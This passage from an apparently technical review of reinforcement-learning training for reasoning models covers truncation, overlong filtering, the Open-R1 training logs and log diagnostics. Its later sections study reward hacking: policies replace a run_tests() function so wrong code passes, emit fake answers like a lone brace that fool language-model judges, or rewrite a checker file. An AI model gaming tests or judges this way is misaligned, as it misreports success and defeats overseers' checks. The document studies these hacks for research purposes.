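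In the table, a mask before averaging pushes neither towards finishing nor away from it, so the rise in the clipped ratio needs some explanation. The policy can often detect partway through that an attempt is going badly. A wrong answer would then receive −1.73, while continuing past the limit brings no penalty. When an attempt is going well, the policy would probably have finished anyway. A policy trained this way may therefore learn to continue past the limit when a correct answer is in doubt, which would also make its finished answers look more accurate. He and colleagues don't test this explanation.

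By the definitions used here, the result is a loss artifact, though the researchers say it "appears to be a form of reward hacking". The policy didn't gain reward, because truncated responses still scored zero and average accuracy fell. The mask changed only how the loss treated those responses, and the problem disappeared when the researchers removed the mask and kept the same rewards. In the logs, the problem appears as a rising clipped ratio alongside rising accuracy on finished responses.

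The researchers then tested the models with a 32K limit, long enough for nearly every response to finish. All three rules gave the same accuracy on the 2024 examination, and the unmasked model used far fewer tokens. Penalising truncated responses also didn't stop the model from improving further when training continued with a higher limit, so He and colleagues left masking out of their final recipe. The experiment covers only one model and one training limit, but it suggests that false penalties do less lasting harm than one would expect from the argument for filtering.

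Liu, Liu and colleagues reached a more favourable view of filtering in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (August 2025). They trained Qwen3-8B and its base version with token limits of 8K, 16K and 20K. Filtering helped substantially at 8K but much less at 20K. With filtering, responses were shorter than in ordinary training at 8K and longer at 20K.

The researchers found that many responses that hit the 20K limit were repeating themselves or unable to stop, so the filter mostly removed failures. At 8K, it removed more responses that were simply long, which would be wrongly penalized without it. Filtering is therefore most justified when the limit is low. But when the filter mostly removes endless repetition, it also protects that repetition from any direct penalty, as kalomaze's argument would predict.

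Liu, Liu and colleagues offer some evidence against this concern. When they trained the instruction-tuned model without the filter, a growing share of its truncated responses were repetitive and never ended, but with the filter that share fell and stayed low. They suggest that the filter helps the policy learn when to stop, because training no longer treats an unfinished response as a failed one. However, the share would also fall if the policy produced more truncated responses that were long but sensible, so the number of endless responses per batch would be a better test.

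The two studies seem to disagree about 8K-token limits, perhaps because they started from different models. Skywork's distilled model already wrote very long responses, so masking the cut-off ones removed about 40% of its data at first. He et al. think the smaller effective batch may explain why masking didn't help. A base model usually starts with shorter responses, so masking would remove less of its data.

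Filtering might also help a model use more tokens than its training limit allowed. *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, which describes a coding model, credits filtering with enabling DeepCoder to work at 64K tokens after training at 32K. This is plausible, since training never penalized the model for reaching 32K. But R1-Zero also benefited from a higher limit, and some of DeepCoder's improvement could likewise come from responses that only needed more tokens to finish.

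### Starting short and extending later

Other projects benefited from truncation by starting with a low limit and raising it during training. In DeepScaleR, the best-known example, Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 40,000 maths problems. Their staged run took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours, compared with the 70,000 they estimated for repeating DeepSeek's procedure on a model this small with at least 32K tokens and about 8,000 steps.

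*FastCuRL* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DeepScaleR team started with a limit of 8K tokens because the model's longest responses often repeated themselves without adding useful reasoning. After about 1,000 steps, responses began to lengthen again, and the team raised the limit to 16K. When improvement slowed about 500 steps later, they raised it to 24K.

| Token limit | Training steps | Score on the 2024 examination at the end |
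|---|---|---|
| 8K | 0 to 1,040 | 33% |
| 16K | 1,040 to 1,520 | 38% |
| 24K | from 1,520 | 43% |

The first stage probably improved the model less than its scores suggest. A copy of the model's documentation, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, gives its starting score as 22.9%, but Luo and colleagues give 28.8% for the same untrained model. The lower figure probably comes from a test with an 8K-token limit. If so, up to six of the first stage's ten points could come from the model learning to finish correct answers that the limit had previously cut off. The final score of 43.1% is still 14 points above the higher starting score, so the model did improve over the whole run.

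Skywork's results show the same thing more clearly. After training at 8K, its maths model was about as accurate on the 2024 examination as before when tested with a 32K limit, but its average response had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. By this measure, the first stage mostly taught the model to give shorter responses without losing accuracy. The rising training reward during that stage would have suggested that the model was getting better at maths.

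The model kept its accuracy on problems it had not trained on, so this shortening isn't reward hacking. The early limit also didn't hold the model back for long. Once He and colleagues raised it, responses lengthened and accuracy improved in both later stages.

They also compared a run that had a 16K limit throughout with a staged run that started at 8K and switched to 16K at step 540. In the staged run, response length and accuracy began to rise immediately after the switch, and accuracy caught up with the other run within about 500 steps. Both runs levelled off at about 60% on the examination, so the main benefit of starting with a shorter limit was saving about 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

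A low limit still wastes data at first, because the policy can't finish many of the harder problems. Song and colleagues note that over 40% of DeepScaleR's responses hit the limit at the start. They tried to avoid this by starting with short prompts, because they expected long questions with many conditions to need long answers. In their run, the share of responses cut off fell to about 10% by step 160. Their model matched DeepScaleR's score of 43.1% on the examination in about 860 steps, while DeepScaleR took 1,750. Prompt length is only a rough guide to how long an answer needs to be, since some of the hardest problems in mathematics can be stated in one sentence.

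### Truncation as a deliberate length penalty

To keep a model's responses brief, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), in *DLER*, set a limit of only 4,000 tokens and gave zero reward to anything longer. With ordinary GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model's responses became shorter, but its accuracy kept falling. They attribute the drop to the training algorithm rather than the penalty.

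At the start of training, all 16 responses to nearly half the questions scored zero, mainly because they were truncated. GRPO gets no training signal from these questions. If only one response to a hard question reaches the right answer within the token limit, GRPO strongly reinforces whatever made it short. When the researchers normalised advantages over the whole batch instead of each group, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher than with GRPO, at a similar response length.

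Another problem was that responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, although shorter responses earned no extra reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues say that easy questions had come to dominate training, with all 16 responses correct for nearly 40% of questions later in the run. That can't be the whole explanation, because those questions provide no training signal in GRPO. More likely, the questions that still had a mix of right and wrong answers mostly had short solutions.

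Adding dynamic sampling fixed the excessive shortening. Responses first shortened quickly, then grew to use most of the available tokens. Since the reward for each response stayed the same, the excessive shortening is best classed as a loss artifact, caused by which questions contributed to the update. To detect it, researchers can log the average response length, the share of questions whose sampled responses all receive zero reward, and the share whose responses are all correct. The full recipe also loosened the clip on probability increases, which had been blocking words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". This recipe cut response length by more than 70% and recovered the lost accuracy.

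Other methods vary the limit to shorten responses while losing less accuracy. *SIRI* (2025) repeatedly shrinks and expands the limit during training, and reports shorter responses and higher accuracy. The NVIDIA team tested tighter limits for questions the model already answers reliably, which shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses by a further 11%.

*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) truncates only unusually long responses in groups where every answer is correct. If any response to a question is wrong, the rule truncates nothing in that group, so it doesn't penalise long attempts at problems the policy is still learning to solve. However, the penalty on easy questions can be severe. If the rule cuts off one of eight correct responses and the verifier gives it zero, ordinary GRPO penalises that response as heavily as it would the only wrong answer in a group of eight.

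## Reading the training logs: the Open-R1 runs of 2025

Most reports on reinforcement learning describe the run that worked. Between February and April 2025, a Hugging Face researcher with the username lewtun also published the Open-R1 runs that failed, with plots and guesses about the causes, and outsiders added their own guesses. The runs had bugs, unstable updates and truncated responses, often at the same time, so they are a realistic test of how much readers can learn about reward hacking from a training log.

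### Two faulty reward functions

In February, lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Applying GRPO to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with LIMO*, trained a small distilled model on a small set of maths problems and warned of a bug in the format reward. DeepSeek's distilled models hardly ever earned that reward, although Qwen and Llama models learned to earn it almost immediately.

*Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models and RL format reward* (lewtun, 2025) gave the explanation a few days later. A chat template is the fixed text that software wraps around each message before a model reads it. DeepSeek's template puts the opening think tag at the end of the prompt, so the model's response starts after the tag. The reward code looked for the tag only in the response, so it never found it. The code also required answer tags, which these models don't normally write, so it could give zero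 to a response that followed DeepSeek's format perfectly.

This bug did little damage, because GRPO learns nothing from a reward that is zero for every response. But a format reward can also stay at zero when the reward code is correct, if the model fails to learn the format. One of lewtun's colleagues trained SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct with a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start, and the model learned both the format and the accuracy rewards. Without the warm-up, it learned the accuracy reward faster and never learned the format. The format reward looks the same in the log in both cases, and the quickest way to tell whether the code is at fault is to run it on a response written by hand in the correct format.

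The bug in the accuracy reward was harder to notice. At the end of March, lewtun was training a baseline with Qwen2.5-7B and found that the code couldn't read some of the reference answers. *Fix accuracy reward for math* (lewtun, 2025) explains that the code searched them only for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, so it failed on plain answers such as "6". When that happened, it gave every response to that problem a reward of 1.

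The programmers chose a reward of 1 deliberately, "to skip this example", according to a code comment quoted by Lynnzake (2025) in *Fail to parse gold solution*. Under GRPO, that almost works, because a question whose responses all get the same reward has no effect on the policy. A default of 0 would do the same, as would 0.5, which agulati18 had suggested weeks earlier in *Solution for Potential Inflation of Reward Metrics* after noticing that the existing default inflated the reported results. Other users preferred to drop such questions entirely, but agulati18 objected that this could hide failures on difficult ones. The choice makes no difference to GRPO's accuracy signal, but it greatly affects the plotted average.

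Suppose the code can't read the reference answer to 40% of the problems, and the policy solves 30% of the rest. The average accuracy reward is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.58. If training raises the policy's accuracy on those remaining problems to 50%, the average climbs to 0.70. The curve starts high, rises smoothly and levels off below 1, as a researcher would expect from a strong base model. Qwen2.5 models solve many maths problems before any reinforcement learning, so a high starting point wouldn't have looked suspicious.

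The default could also affect training if there was a format reward. When a maths problem's reference answer was unreadable, the format reward would decide the advantages, however small its weight, as it does in groups where every answer is wrong. Training on that problem would then have taught the model only to write the tags.

By the definitions used here, this was a bug that the policy did not hack. Every response got the same undeserved reward, so no behaviour could collect more of it. Someone could have found the problem without a reward curve, because the old code printed a message whenever it failed to read an answer. Lynnzake saw these messages repeatedly while training a small Qwen model and asked about them on 12 March, almost three weeks before the fix. The fix came with a simpler check, which the old code failed. It gives the reward function a wrong answer and confirms that the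 reward is not 1.

lewtun's version returns no reward when it can't read the reference answer, and according to Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, the company's training library TRL now does the same.

### Exploding responses and reused batches

After the accuracy reward was repaired, lewtun started a new series of runs. lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, reported on them over the first eleven days of April. The long-term goal was to match the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning alone. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Big-Math, a large collection of maths problems with checkable answers. The public run report, *R1-Zero-like training for math*, describes three baselines of about 25,000 problems each, one drawn from the whole collection and the others from its medium and hard problems. lewtun judged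 difficulty by how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved each problem.

The first curves looked fairly stable, with accuracy and response length both rising. By 4 April, lewtun had found that ordinary GRPO became unstable and that response lengths rose sharply midway through training. Training was more stable when the current policy replaced the reference model in the KL penalty every 100 steps, or about six times per run, and more stable still without the penalty. The last result surprised lewtun, who had expected removing the penalty to cause more runaway responses.

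The way GRPO code usually estimates the penalty may explain the result. As He and colleagues write it, the penalty for one token is

$$D = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where π_ref and π_θ are the probabilities that the reference model and the policy give to that token. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy has reduced it to 0.001, the ratio is 500 and the penalty is about 493. Even with a weight of 0.001, this contributes about 0.5 to the loss, which is comparable to an ordinary advantage. A few such tokens could therefore upset an update. Refreshing the reference model brings the ratio back to 1, and dropping the penalty removes the problem, so both of lewtun's remedies fit this account, though lewtun did not test it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* now lists a KL weight of zero as the default,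 citing other projects that had managed without the penalty.

lewtun also tried updating the policy two or four times on each batch of responses instead of once. With four updates, training went about 1.5 times as fast but was less stable, whether or not it included a KL penalty. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, didn't help. Neither did dividing the loss by the length of the longest response in the batch.

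Overlong filtering made the runs with four updates mostly stable, but the clipped ratio still grew to about 10% before falling again. On some prompts, the policy wrote gibberish until it ran out of tokens. For example, when given a question about fifteen dwarves with coloured hats and matching teacups, it wrote four orderly steps, then partway through the fifth began generating word fragments joined by hyphens.

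The gibberish responses earned zero reward, so they weren't reward hacking. They are best classed as a loss artifact, since they appeared alongside a change in how often the loss used each batch. The filter may have helped them persist by preventing any direct penalty.

In their Skywork runs, He and colleagues found similar trouble with reused batches and isolated the cause more carefully. After the first update, the responses in a batch come from an older version of the policy. With two or four updates per batch, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices of next token are, soon fell close to zero, and test scores stopped improving consistently. Splitting a batch into smaller pieces also makes each update noisier, so they ran a comparison with equally small batches and only one update for each. Entropy didn't collapse, and test scores eventually overtook those of the runs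 with several updates, which suggests that the outdated responses were the main problem. Open-R1's failure may have been a different one with the same trigger, though, because gibberish usually goes with high entropy, and Skywork's entropy fell.

### A format reward that was too strict, then too strong

The strict format reward used in April required a response to begin with the opening think tag and put line breaks in exactly the right places. The policy never learned this format. When lewtun added a softer reward that relaxed both requirements, the policy learned the soft format quickly and then the strict one. GRPO can only reinforce a format that at least one response in the group already has, and the softer reward presumably gave the policy an intermediate step it could reach by chance.

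The soft reward made training unstable when it had the same weight as the accuracy reward. By 11 April, lewtun recommended a weight of about 0.25 to 0.5. The weight matters only in groups with both right and wrong answers, and a model as capable as Qwen2.5-7B would have had many of those.

Learning to use the tags also shortened the policy's responses, which had grown to a peak early in training. lewtun noticed the same peak and dip in many other R1-Zero reproductions. During the dip, the policy was mostly learning where to put its answer, but someone who plotted only length might mistake the dip for a loss of reasoning.

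Two changes that other projects recommended had little effect on the rewards. Allowing larger increases in token probability, as DAPO does, made responses somewhat longer. Computing advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, produced smaller updates and less drift from the reference model. lewtun pointed out that the team had not yet measured how either change affected performance on tests.

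### Higher rewards, lower test scores

For the new baseline, lewtun did measure test performance. The run had no KL penalty, used overlong filtering and made one pass over about 20,000 Big-Math problems. Rewards rose throughout, but scores on MATH-500 and AIME24, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, improved at first and then declined.

Small changes on AIME24 mean very little because it has only 30 problems. In the discussion of the February runs, a reader posted a result of 50% for one of DeepSeek's distilled models, with a standard error of 9.3 percentage points. For those runs, lewtun had reported a gain of about ten points on AIME24 while the accuracy reward stayed rather flat. Another reader objected that the plot looked more like a spike than a steady improvement. If researchers evaluate many checkpoints and report the best, they will often pick a lucky one. MATH-500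 is much less noisy, with a standard error of about two points for a model that scores 75%. The April decline appeared on both tests, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

lewtun's first suggestion, which came from another researcher, was a mismatch between the training problems and the tests, either in difficulty or in type. To examine difficulty, lewtun removed the easier problems from Big-Math in stages. Test scores improved with each stage and the collapse became milder. The run on the two hardest levels was still in progress when lewtun reported this, and its scores had already dipped slightly. The middle run also failed to learn the format reward and began to write very long responses, so the runs differed in more than the difficulty of their problems.

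He and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they trained an early 32-billion-parameter version of their model on the problems from DeepScaleR. Its AIME24 score improved slightly, dropped sharply after 300 steps and ended up where it had started. Training went much better with the same settings and Skywork's own mixture, which included more hard problems. DeepScaleR's problems had worked well for smaller models, but more of them are probably too easy for a larger model to learn from. Wrong reference answers seem a less likely cause, because when the researchers added problems whose answers might be wrong, the model learned only a little more slowly at first, and the difference over 900 steps was negligible.

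To test whether the type of problem mattered, lewtun switched to DAPO's training set, which consists of competition problems much like those on the two tests. Rewards and test scores then rose together. This is the most encouraging result in the logbook, but we can't tell from it which property of the data mattered, because the DAPO problems also differ from Big-Math in difficulty and all have integer answers, which a rule-based verifier has fewer chances to misjudge.

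### The dispute over batch size

In a later post, which kalomaze quotes, the Open-R1 team said it had found the cause of the eval collapse. The baseline had used 32 questions per batch. With 128, the team wrote, "the eval collapse goes away and performance is roughly stable".

An average over few questions is noisy, and a batch of 32 was small compared with other projects. *Prompt Augmentation Scales up GRPO Training on Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) lists batch sizes of 128 for Dr. GRPO, 512 for DAPO and 1,024 for SimpleRL-Zoo. In *GRPO++*, a guide to the algorithm, Wolfe calls small batches one of the most common mistakes in this kind of training.

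kalomaze looked at the plots in the same post and disagreed with the team's interpretation. This is how kalomaze describes each run:

| Label | 32 questions | 64 questions | 128 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | not listed | collapsed | no collapse yet |
| AIME 2024 | collapsed | no collapse yet | possibly starting to collapse |

In the second row, the run with 64 questions looks better than the one with 128. If larger batches were the cure, the runs with 128 should look the most stable in both rows. But kalomaze's reading also depends on the shapes of a few curves, and a slight decline on AIME24 could easily be noise.

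The word "yet" matters because the runs with larger batches may have been too short to show a collapse. One pass over 20,000 problems takes 625 updates with batches of 32, but only 156 with batches of 128. Unless the team trained for longer with the larger batches, those runs stopped after a quarter as many updates, and a collapse that needs several hundred updates would not have appeared. *Prompt Augmentation Scales up GRPO Training on Mathematical Reasoning* attributes the limited length of earlier runs, between 5 and 20 passes through the data, to instability and collapse in longer training. Those earlier runs used the larger batches, so batch size may delay a collapse without preventing it.

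Small batches don't always cause a collapse either. R1-Zero itself trained on 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps. He et al. tried batches of 16 and 32 questions, with 16 responses to each question and one update per batch. Test scores improved steadily.

Batch size and difficulty may be parts of the same problem. If a policy solves a question 90% of the time, all eight responses are correct in 43% of groups, and those groups give GRPO no learning signal. In a batch of 32 such questions, only about 18 affect the update. Removing easy problems and enlarging the batch would both increase that number, so if one remedy works, the other explanation could still be right.

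kalomaze suspects the overlong filter, whose tilt towards easier problems would do the most harm on a test like AIME24. This fits the decline, but nobody has tested it on these runs. The obvious experiment would repeat the failed baseline with the filter switched off and everything else unchanged. lewtun had called the filter essential to stability, particularly with reused batches, which may be why the logbook includes no such run.

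Some evidence suggests that the filter isn't enough to cause a collapse by itself. If the team kept it on for the DAPO problems, as its recommendations on the same day suggest, test scores rose despite it. DeepCoder also trained with the filter, and The Decoder reports that its accuracy was 54% with 16,000 tokens of context and 58% with 32,000. Part of that increase may come from the longer context, but it is hard to reconcile with a filter that steadily ruins performance on difficult problems.

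Of the four explanations, the two about training data have the best support, because changing the data changed the outcome in both the Open-R1 and the Skywork runs. Batch size probably contributed. The explanation that blames the filter is plausible but untested.

### How scores can fall without a hack

Researchers who suspect reward hacking usually look for rising reward with falling test scores. The April baseline can produce this pattern even if the verifier judges every answer correctly.

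Suppose 80% of the training problems are easy and 20% are hard. At the start, the policy solves 80% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones, for an average reward of 0.70. During training it learns to commit to its first approach, so it makes fewer careless errors on easy problems but gets stuck more often on hard ones. It now solves 92% of the easy problems and 22% of the hard ones. Its average reward has risen to 0.78, all of it earned with correct answers, but its score on a test of only hard problems has dropped from 30% to 22%.

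This is over-optimisation, in which training improves one measure so far that it harms the ability the researchers care about. lewtun commented on the early decline in MATH-500 that the policy was probably over-optimising for this particular dataset. The reward function was supposed to measure whether the policy answered the dataset's problems correctly, and there is no sign that it failed to do so, though one could argue that a poor choice of problems is itself a flaw in the reward.

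Memorisation is also unlikely, because the baseline made a single pass over its problems. Unless the dataset contained near-duplicates, the policy had not trained on a problem before answering it. If the accuracy reward still rose, the policy was getting better at problems like those in Big-Math. The total reward is weaker evidence because it also rises as the policy learns to use the tags, so the accuracy reward needs its own curve.

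The policy may still have hacked the reward, for instance by writing answers that the verifier wrongly accepted. To check, the team could have scored the saved training responses with a second verifier. If scores improved equally under both verifiers, the explanation would have to lie in the data or the updates. Splitting the results by difficulty would then show whether the policy had become better at easy problems and worse at hard ones.

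Even the sampling method can reverse the apparent result. *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument*, the small 2026 study that also tested a format-only reward, reports on a model trained with a reward for getting the last number in the response right. With random sampling, as in training, the model's accuracy by that measure rose from 26.5% to 32.5%. But when the models always chose the most likely next token and a separate language model judged the answers, the trained model solved 32% of 50 problems and the untrained one solved 46%. The trained model's additional errors were mostly small arithmetic slips, with no sign of a trick. The study attributes the reversal mainly to the sampling, because the untrained model did much better when it always chose the most likely token. The exact figures are uncertain, but a team that trains with one sampling method and tests with another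 could mistake this effect for hacking.

### Failures and precautions in other projects

While choosing a training set for DeepCoder, Luo, Tan and colleagues tried several popular collections of programming problems and found that some had flawed or missing tests. These problems often gave no useful reward or a misleading one, which made training unstable. The team kept only problems whose official solution passes all the tests, a check similar to confirming that a maths verifier can parse its reference answers. This removes tests that reject correct programs, but it can't detect tests so weak that an incorrect program also passes.

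The reward function addresses part of that second problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, a program earns a reward only if it passes every sampled test within a time limit, which is meant to stop the policy from printing memorised answers to public tests. If a problem has 15 tests and the policy has memorised the expected outputs of three, printing them would earn 20% of the maximum under a reward for each test passed, but nothing under DeepCoder's rule. The finished model solved 60.6% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from.

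Wolfe reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained its open Olmo 3 models on batches of 64 questions, with eight responses to each, after removing questions that were too easy or too difficult. The Open-R1 team settled on twice as many questions per batch. The filtering probably made Olmo 3's batches more informative, since fewer groups of responses would have been all right or all wrong, but Wolfe describes no run without it.

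PURE, the project whose policy learned to write "Thank you.", checked its learned reward against reference answers. Its public *Logs of PURE* include a measure called "match", the share of responses for which the two agree. They agree if the reward is positive and the response's answer is correct, or if the reward is zero or negative and the answer is wrong. When a policy hacks the learned reward, the average reward rises while the match falls. Open-R1 had no comparable check because its only measure of accuracy during training was the reward itself.

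### Matching log signals to causes

The loss is usually the least informative curve in a GRPO log. With one update per batch, the policy being updated is the same one that generated the responses, so every probability ratio equals 1. The advantages in each group add up to zero, which leaves only the KL penalty times its weight in the plotted loss. The rewards still determine how the update changes the policy. During the February runs, a reader noticed that lewtun's plots of the loss and the KL penalty had nearly the same shape, and suspected that the penalty was outweighing the reward. The resemblance isn't evidence of that, but the reader may have been right about the weight, since lewtun had set it to 0.04, forty times DeepSeek's value.

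lewtun found the clipped ratio much more useful for spotting a run that was going wrong. But nearly every signal has at least two possible causes, and separating them takes a further check.

| Log signal | What it may mean | Check that tells the causes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is high from the first step | Strong base model, or a verifier that gives reward by default | Submit wrong answers to the verifier and count the reference answers it can't read |
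| Format reward stays at zero | Policy never produces the format, or the code can't see the tags | Run the reward code on a correct response written by hand, using the same chat template |
| Reward rises while test scores fall | Hacking, over-optimisation on easy or unrepresentative problems, or unstable updates | Rescore training responses with a second verifier, split accuracy by difficulty, then change the data or batch size separately |
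| Test score jumps at one checkpoint | Real improvement, or noise on a small test | Evaluate neighbouring checkpoints, with many samples per problem and a larger test |
| Reward rises while the clipped ratio falls | Better answers, or the same answers in fewer tokens | Test the model before and after training with a limit high enough for nearly all responses to finish |
| Clipped ratio rises | Longer sound reasoning, endless repetition, or gibberish | Read the truncated responses, then rerun with one update per batch and without the filter |
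| Responses grow after reward levels off | Loss artifact, or slow progress on hard problems | Plot correct and wrong responses separately and rerun without the division by length |
| Responses suddenly become shorter | Policy is learning the tags, or has found an empty answer that earns reward | Compare the timing with the format reward and read the shortest responses that earned full reward |
| Entropy falls close to zero | Policy has settled on one way of answering, often after repeated use of each batch | Rerun with one update per batch and compare test scores |
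| Learned reward rises while its match with reference answers falls | Policy is hacking the learned reward | Read the highest-scoring wrong responses and look for a shared trick |
| Test scores rise early in the run | New ability, or a habit the base model already had | Train a second copy with random rewards and compare the gains |

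## Finding out how a hack begins: controlled experiments on open models

A training log can show when a policy began to hack its reward, but rarely why it began then or why the policy in a similar run never did. To find out, researchers have built small training environments with known loopholes, so that they can count every hack and change one condition at a time.

All of these experiments depend on the same requirement. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy has actually written, so a hack can't spread unless the policy already produces it now and then. Suppose a policy uses a particular hack in 1% of its responses. The chance that a group of 16 responses contains at least one is

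$$1-(1-0.01)^{16}\approx 0.149$$

so the hack appears in about 15% of groups. In a training step with 16 groups, that comes to two or three hacks. At a rate of one in 10,000, the policy would produce one hack about every 39 steps.

GRPO reinforces a successful hack most strongly when the other 15 responses in its group are all wrong, and not at all when they are all correct. A rare hack should therefore spread fastest on problems the policy can't yet solve.

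### A coding loophole that Qwen3-4B learned to exploit

A testbed from December 2025 shows how rare a hack can be at the start. Its developers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but they didn't show the function or say that the model could change it. If the submitted code defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one. The model could then earn full reward for a wrong solution by writing tests that the solution passed.

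Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. With 256 responses per step, that is about one attempt every four steps. Even so, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after 80 to 100 steps in every run the developers observed. After 200 steps, the trained models hacked on about 79% of attempts at test problems, and another 14% of responses contained both a correct solution and a replacement test function. The untrained model and models trained on the same problems with the loophole closed almost never hacked. The test prompts also varied the test function's name, so the trained models had not just memorised "run_tests".

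A model could reasonably read the prompt as asking it to write run_tests() itself, so the developers tried a version explaining that the function checks test cases and raises an error when one fails. The model still learned to hack, but on only about 21% of attempts, down from 79%. This was a single run, so chance may explain part of the drop, but the vague wording probably caused some of the original hacking. Confusion is still a poor explanation for the replacement functions that returned immediately without testing anything.

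Another experiment suggests how such a rare behaviour starts. The developers used the real tests to find every successful hack and excluded them from the update. Attempts to replace the test function still became more common, and the final models hacked 0.9% of the time. GRPO reinforces whole responses, so rewarding a correct solution that happens to include its own test function makes such functions more likely. When the policy later gets a problem wrong, including one can get the wrong answer rewarded.

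### How fast a rare hack spreads

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measures how the frequency of a hack at the start of training affects how quickly the model learns it. The company, which provides infrastructure for reinforcement learning, trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word, a different one in each run.

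| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Steps until half the responses contained it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (48% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks take longer to learn but are still a risk. The trend is clear, but the lowest rates are rough estimates. All six percentages are multiples of 1/640, which suggests a sample of 640 stories, only one of which mentioned Tuesday. Some hacks must also be too rare to learn in practice, because a run of 100 steps with 128 responses each would probably never produce a word that appears in one story in a million.

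In a second set of runs, the model wrote short texts under constraints, such as using no commas, and the hidden word was "silver". The total reward was

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{visible}} + w\,R_{\text{hidden}}$$

where w is the weight of the hidden reward. When the visible reward averaged seven constraints that the policy could gradually learn to meet, it took 77 steps for "silver" to reach half the responses. It took 47 steps when only the easiest constraint counted, which the policy met from the start, and 38 when a response had to meet every constraint at once, which it almost never did. In both of the faster cases, nearly every response got the same visible reward. The word "silver" then decided the advantages, just as a format reward does when every answer in a group is wrong.

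A planted word always earns its reward, but a real judge accepts a given fake answer only some of the time. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two rates into a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

Here N is the number of responses per step, p is the share that use a particular fake answer, and a is the chance that the judge accepts it. Exposure is therefore the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

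The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with seven language models as judges, and looked for 14 kinds of fake answer that had fooled judges in earlier work, such as a lone opening brace. On its own, the policy wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and it never hacked in three control runs of 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on examples that included the fake answers, each at a rate between 0.3% and 4%, before training it with the judges.

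Twelve of the 33 runs that followed this fine-tuning led to hacking. In all 12, the fake answer with the highest exposure took over first. But in only six of those runs was it the answer the judge accepted most often, and in only two was it the answer the policy wrote most often. It had received between 234 and 804 undeserved rewards by the time it took over, and answers with higher exposure took over sooner.

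All 12 cases came from the 21 runs on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, rather than the 12 runs on easy problems. The judges accepted fake answers equally often in both sets, but early in training they accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems, compared with nearly two-thirds for easy ones. An accepted fake answer therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

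Prime Intellect's hidden word spread quickly even when the task was too easy, which seems to conflict with this. But a response could include "silver" and still meet the visible constraint, so the hack always added reward. A fake answer replaces a real one, and on an easy problem it earns no more than the correct answers do.

Exposure also helps explain why, in the Hong Kong experiments on learned judges, a policy exploited a fine-tuned judge but never its untrained version, although stray symbols often fooled both. Lyu and colleagues tested the two judges with the same starting policies. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems and the untrained one on 13%. On hard problems, the policy hacked the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the untrained one only in the run where its exposure was highest. The untrained judge could evidently be hacked too, but it gave out undeserved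 rewards more slowly.

These runs had an artificial starting point because fake answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In six later runs, the researchers planted only two kinds of fake answer, which together made up 3% to 4% of the examples, and they could again identify the first hack from exposure every time. In four of the six, the first hack was the kind the judge accepted less often. It came first because the policy wrote it at least 3.6 times as often as the other kind.

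The timing of a hack is harder to predict. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, nearly all with the run_tests() loophole, and recorded the first step at which at least half the responses were hacks. A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach that point than one that hacked less often. Runs reached it sooner when training began with the easy problems, perhaps because the hard problems then came later and produced fewer correct answers to compete with the hacks.

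Sampling more responses per problem could also make the hack take over earlier. This may be partly because a run with 64 responses per problem generates four times as many responses per step as one with 16, so it can produce the same number of hacks in a quarter of the steps.

Runs with identical settings varied a lot. When Deng and colleagues used the median takeover step of five runs to predict the median of five others, the average error was 24%. They built a simulator that tracks how likely the policy is to solve, hack or fail each problem, and how a reward on one problem changes its behaviour on the rest. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the larger model's median takeover step with an error of 11%. They also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the training problems, which delayed the takeover by 97% on average compared with four simpler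 orderings.

### Hacks inherited from fine-tuning data

Lyu and colleagues planted their fake answers on purpose, but Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that a standard way of preparing fine-tuning data can plant hacks by accident. Their environment turns the Countdown number game into a coding task with two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other has the code that checks it. The policy returns both files and earns its reward if the check passes, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target or rewrite the check. The researchers can tell which it did by testing the answer against the original puzzle.

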